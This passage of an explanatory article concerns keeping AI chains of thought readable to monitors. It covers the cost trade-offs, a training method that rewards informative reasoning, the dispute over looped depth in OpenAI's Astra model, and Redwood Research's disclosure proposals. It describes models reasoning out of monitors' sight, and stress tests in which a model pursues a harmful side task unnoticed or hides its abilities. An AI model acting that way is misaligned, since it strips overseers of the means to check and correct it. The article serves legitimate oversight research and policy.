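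Tests of released models also show a decline. OpenAI says in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it takes this decline seriously. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the decline continued in some tests of the next version.

### The price of keeping reasoning readable

A developer can also choose to trade efficiency for readability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor. The smaller model does more of its work in text that an overseer can read, but it uses more inference compute to reach the same result.

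In the earlier cost comparison, the small model cost 1 cent more per attempt than the large one. If both succeeded equally often, a company handling a billion requests a day would pay an extra $3.65 billion a year to use the small one, which is more than the $3 billion gain from switching in the payoff table. It could reduce the bill by using the small model only where monitoring matters most, such as for agents with access to the company's own computers.

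This option doesn't help with problems that only the largest model can solve, even at full effort. Developers also have the most reason to want a readable record for these problems, because nobody has seen a model solve them before.

Training might make readability cheaper. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a stage that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They use mutual information, which measures how much reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

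information in the chain = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the chain.

Suppose a model gives unsafe answers half the time, and a reader who sees only the questions can't tell which ones. The reader's uncertainty is 1 bit per answer. If reading the chain of thought lets them predict correctly 90% of the time, whether the prediction is "safe" or "unsafe", the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the chain carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the answer is unsafe.

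The method needs no monitor during training, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. It improved monitorability in three models whose earlier training had reduced it. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models without this problem. These results are good evidence that some losses of monitorability are reversible. They are weaker evidence about frontier models, because the three models were test cases rather than products of ordinary training, and a stronger model may be able to do the dangerous part of a task without writing out any steps.

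Pachocki also sees promise in combining chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors that have direct access to a network's internal activity. These internal monitors could look for reasoning that never appears in the text, but developers would have to show that they work, and would have no written record of that reasoning to check the results against.

### The dispute over Astra's loops

The Information's report about recurrent depth in Astra alarmed AI safety experts. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines (Kahn, 2026, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the technique potentially reckless. He pointed out that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the July attack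 on Hugging Face.

Pachocki replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This is a good answer to the claim that OpenAI had already abandoned readable reasoning, because a model of that depth should still need written steps for long tasks. He also promised more details about the architecture. But outsiders had to take his word for the figure, and several critics were more worried about what would come next than about Astra itself.

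Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was concerned that OpenAI might have trained the model to use many loops and then restricted it to a few. If so, OpenAI could easily increase the number later under pressure from a competitor. Pachocki's statement doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the model as OpenAI runs it now. The strongest evidence against this concern is that published experiments on looping mostly found small or no gains from more than a few passes. That makes a sudden increase to hundreds of loops less likely, though OpenAI may have a better method.

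Greenblatt also feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, whatever OpenAI did. His colleague Buck Shlegeris shared this fear, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. DeepSeek's R1 had shown how quickly developers can follow one another. The strongest objection is that competitors may gain little by copying the technique. The published savings at equal compute are modest, so better pretraining would probably help them more than loops. Even so, a company may try a technique just because it believes the leading model uses it.

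Raschka argued that enlarging an ordinary model has a similar effect. On this view, it makes little sense to worry about 50 layers that run twice but not about 100 ordinary layers. The comparison holds at equal depth, and reusing the same layers may even restrict what the model can compute.

Loops differ from ordinary layers mainly in how easily a developer can add more. Extra ordinary layers add computation to every step of pretraining, and a developer can't add them afterwards by changing a setting. With a looped model, a developer can do most of the training with few passes and run the model with more later, as happened with Huginn. Looping could also give overseers a candidate word to read after each pass, if the model is trained to stop after any number of passes, though one word per pass shows much less than a written argument.

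Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Korbak blamed the decline in monitorability on smarter models, not architecture. Pachocki had also expected the decline to continue for reasons unrelated to architecture. The November study supports their main point, since it found that better pretraining alone improves unwritten reasoning. But it found that some architectural changes do too, so the critics were right to ask about the design.

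### What companies could disclose

A week after the launch, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked AI companies to do three things:

- Report how much unreadable reasoning their architectures allow, with outside verification.
- Share their evidence about monitorability every six months or so, and let outside experts see the unredacted results and run their own tests.
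- Publish a policy explaining which designs they consider risky, what tests would show such a design to be safe, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

For the first request, Redwood suggests using Google DeepMind's measure, opaque serial depth. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that only the company's staff use. An outside evaluator might not need to see the design, because interviews with staff and a way for employees to report a false figure could be enough. Redwood also wants companies to say whether their agents exchange unreadable vectors, since short computations in each agent could combine into a long hidden one.

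Measuring only depth would miss much of the problem that OpenAI found in November, because better pretraining can improve what a model does without written reasoning even if the number of layers stays the same. Redwood proposes comparing gains with and without a chain of thought on the same capability index. Suppose past models gained 2 points with a chain of thought for every point they gained without one. A new design that gains 4 points with a chain of thought would then be expected to gain 2 without one. If it gains 6 instead, it has increased hidden reasoning disproportionately.

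The outside experts could also run stress tests. In one version, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and tries to complete both without a monitor noticing. Researchers would first give it a simple instruction, then an optimised one, and finally train it, because a model that fails at first might succeed with practice or might be hiding what it can do.

In the two-developer example, reports every six months would limit how long a switch could stay secret. A secret switch would then be unprofitable if both companies expected to compete for more than a year and would respond to each other's reports. Redwood accepts that the reports would reveal some intellectual property but considers the public interest more important. Its proposal to verify depth without showing outsiders the design would limit this disclosure, but its request for unredacted test results is harder to reconcile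 with companies' preference for secrecy.

OpenAI's November study and its release of monitorability tests partly meet the second request, but a company's account of its own models isn't an outside review. OpenAI has also said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit". Gizmodo notes that the company hasn't defined this limit, so an auditor can't check whether OpenAI is complying with it.

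Google DeepMind has published a method for calculating opaque serial depth that other companies can use, and Anthropic has published its pretraining losses. In December, draganover called on all frontier developers to publish how their models' pretraining losses relate to what the models can do without written reasoning, and credited OpenAI with having done so.

Pachocki has also asked developers to agree on common standards for testing models and for challenging the safety arguments behind them before first use, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that his November post doesn't describe any other developer accepting his proposed limits. In September he suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce mandatory safety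 standards, which could also bind developers unwilling to sign a voluntary agreement.
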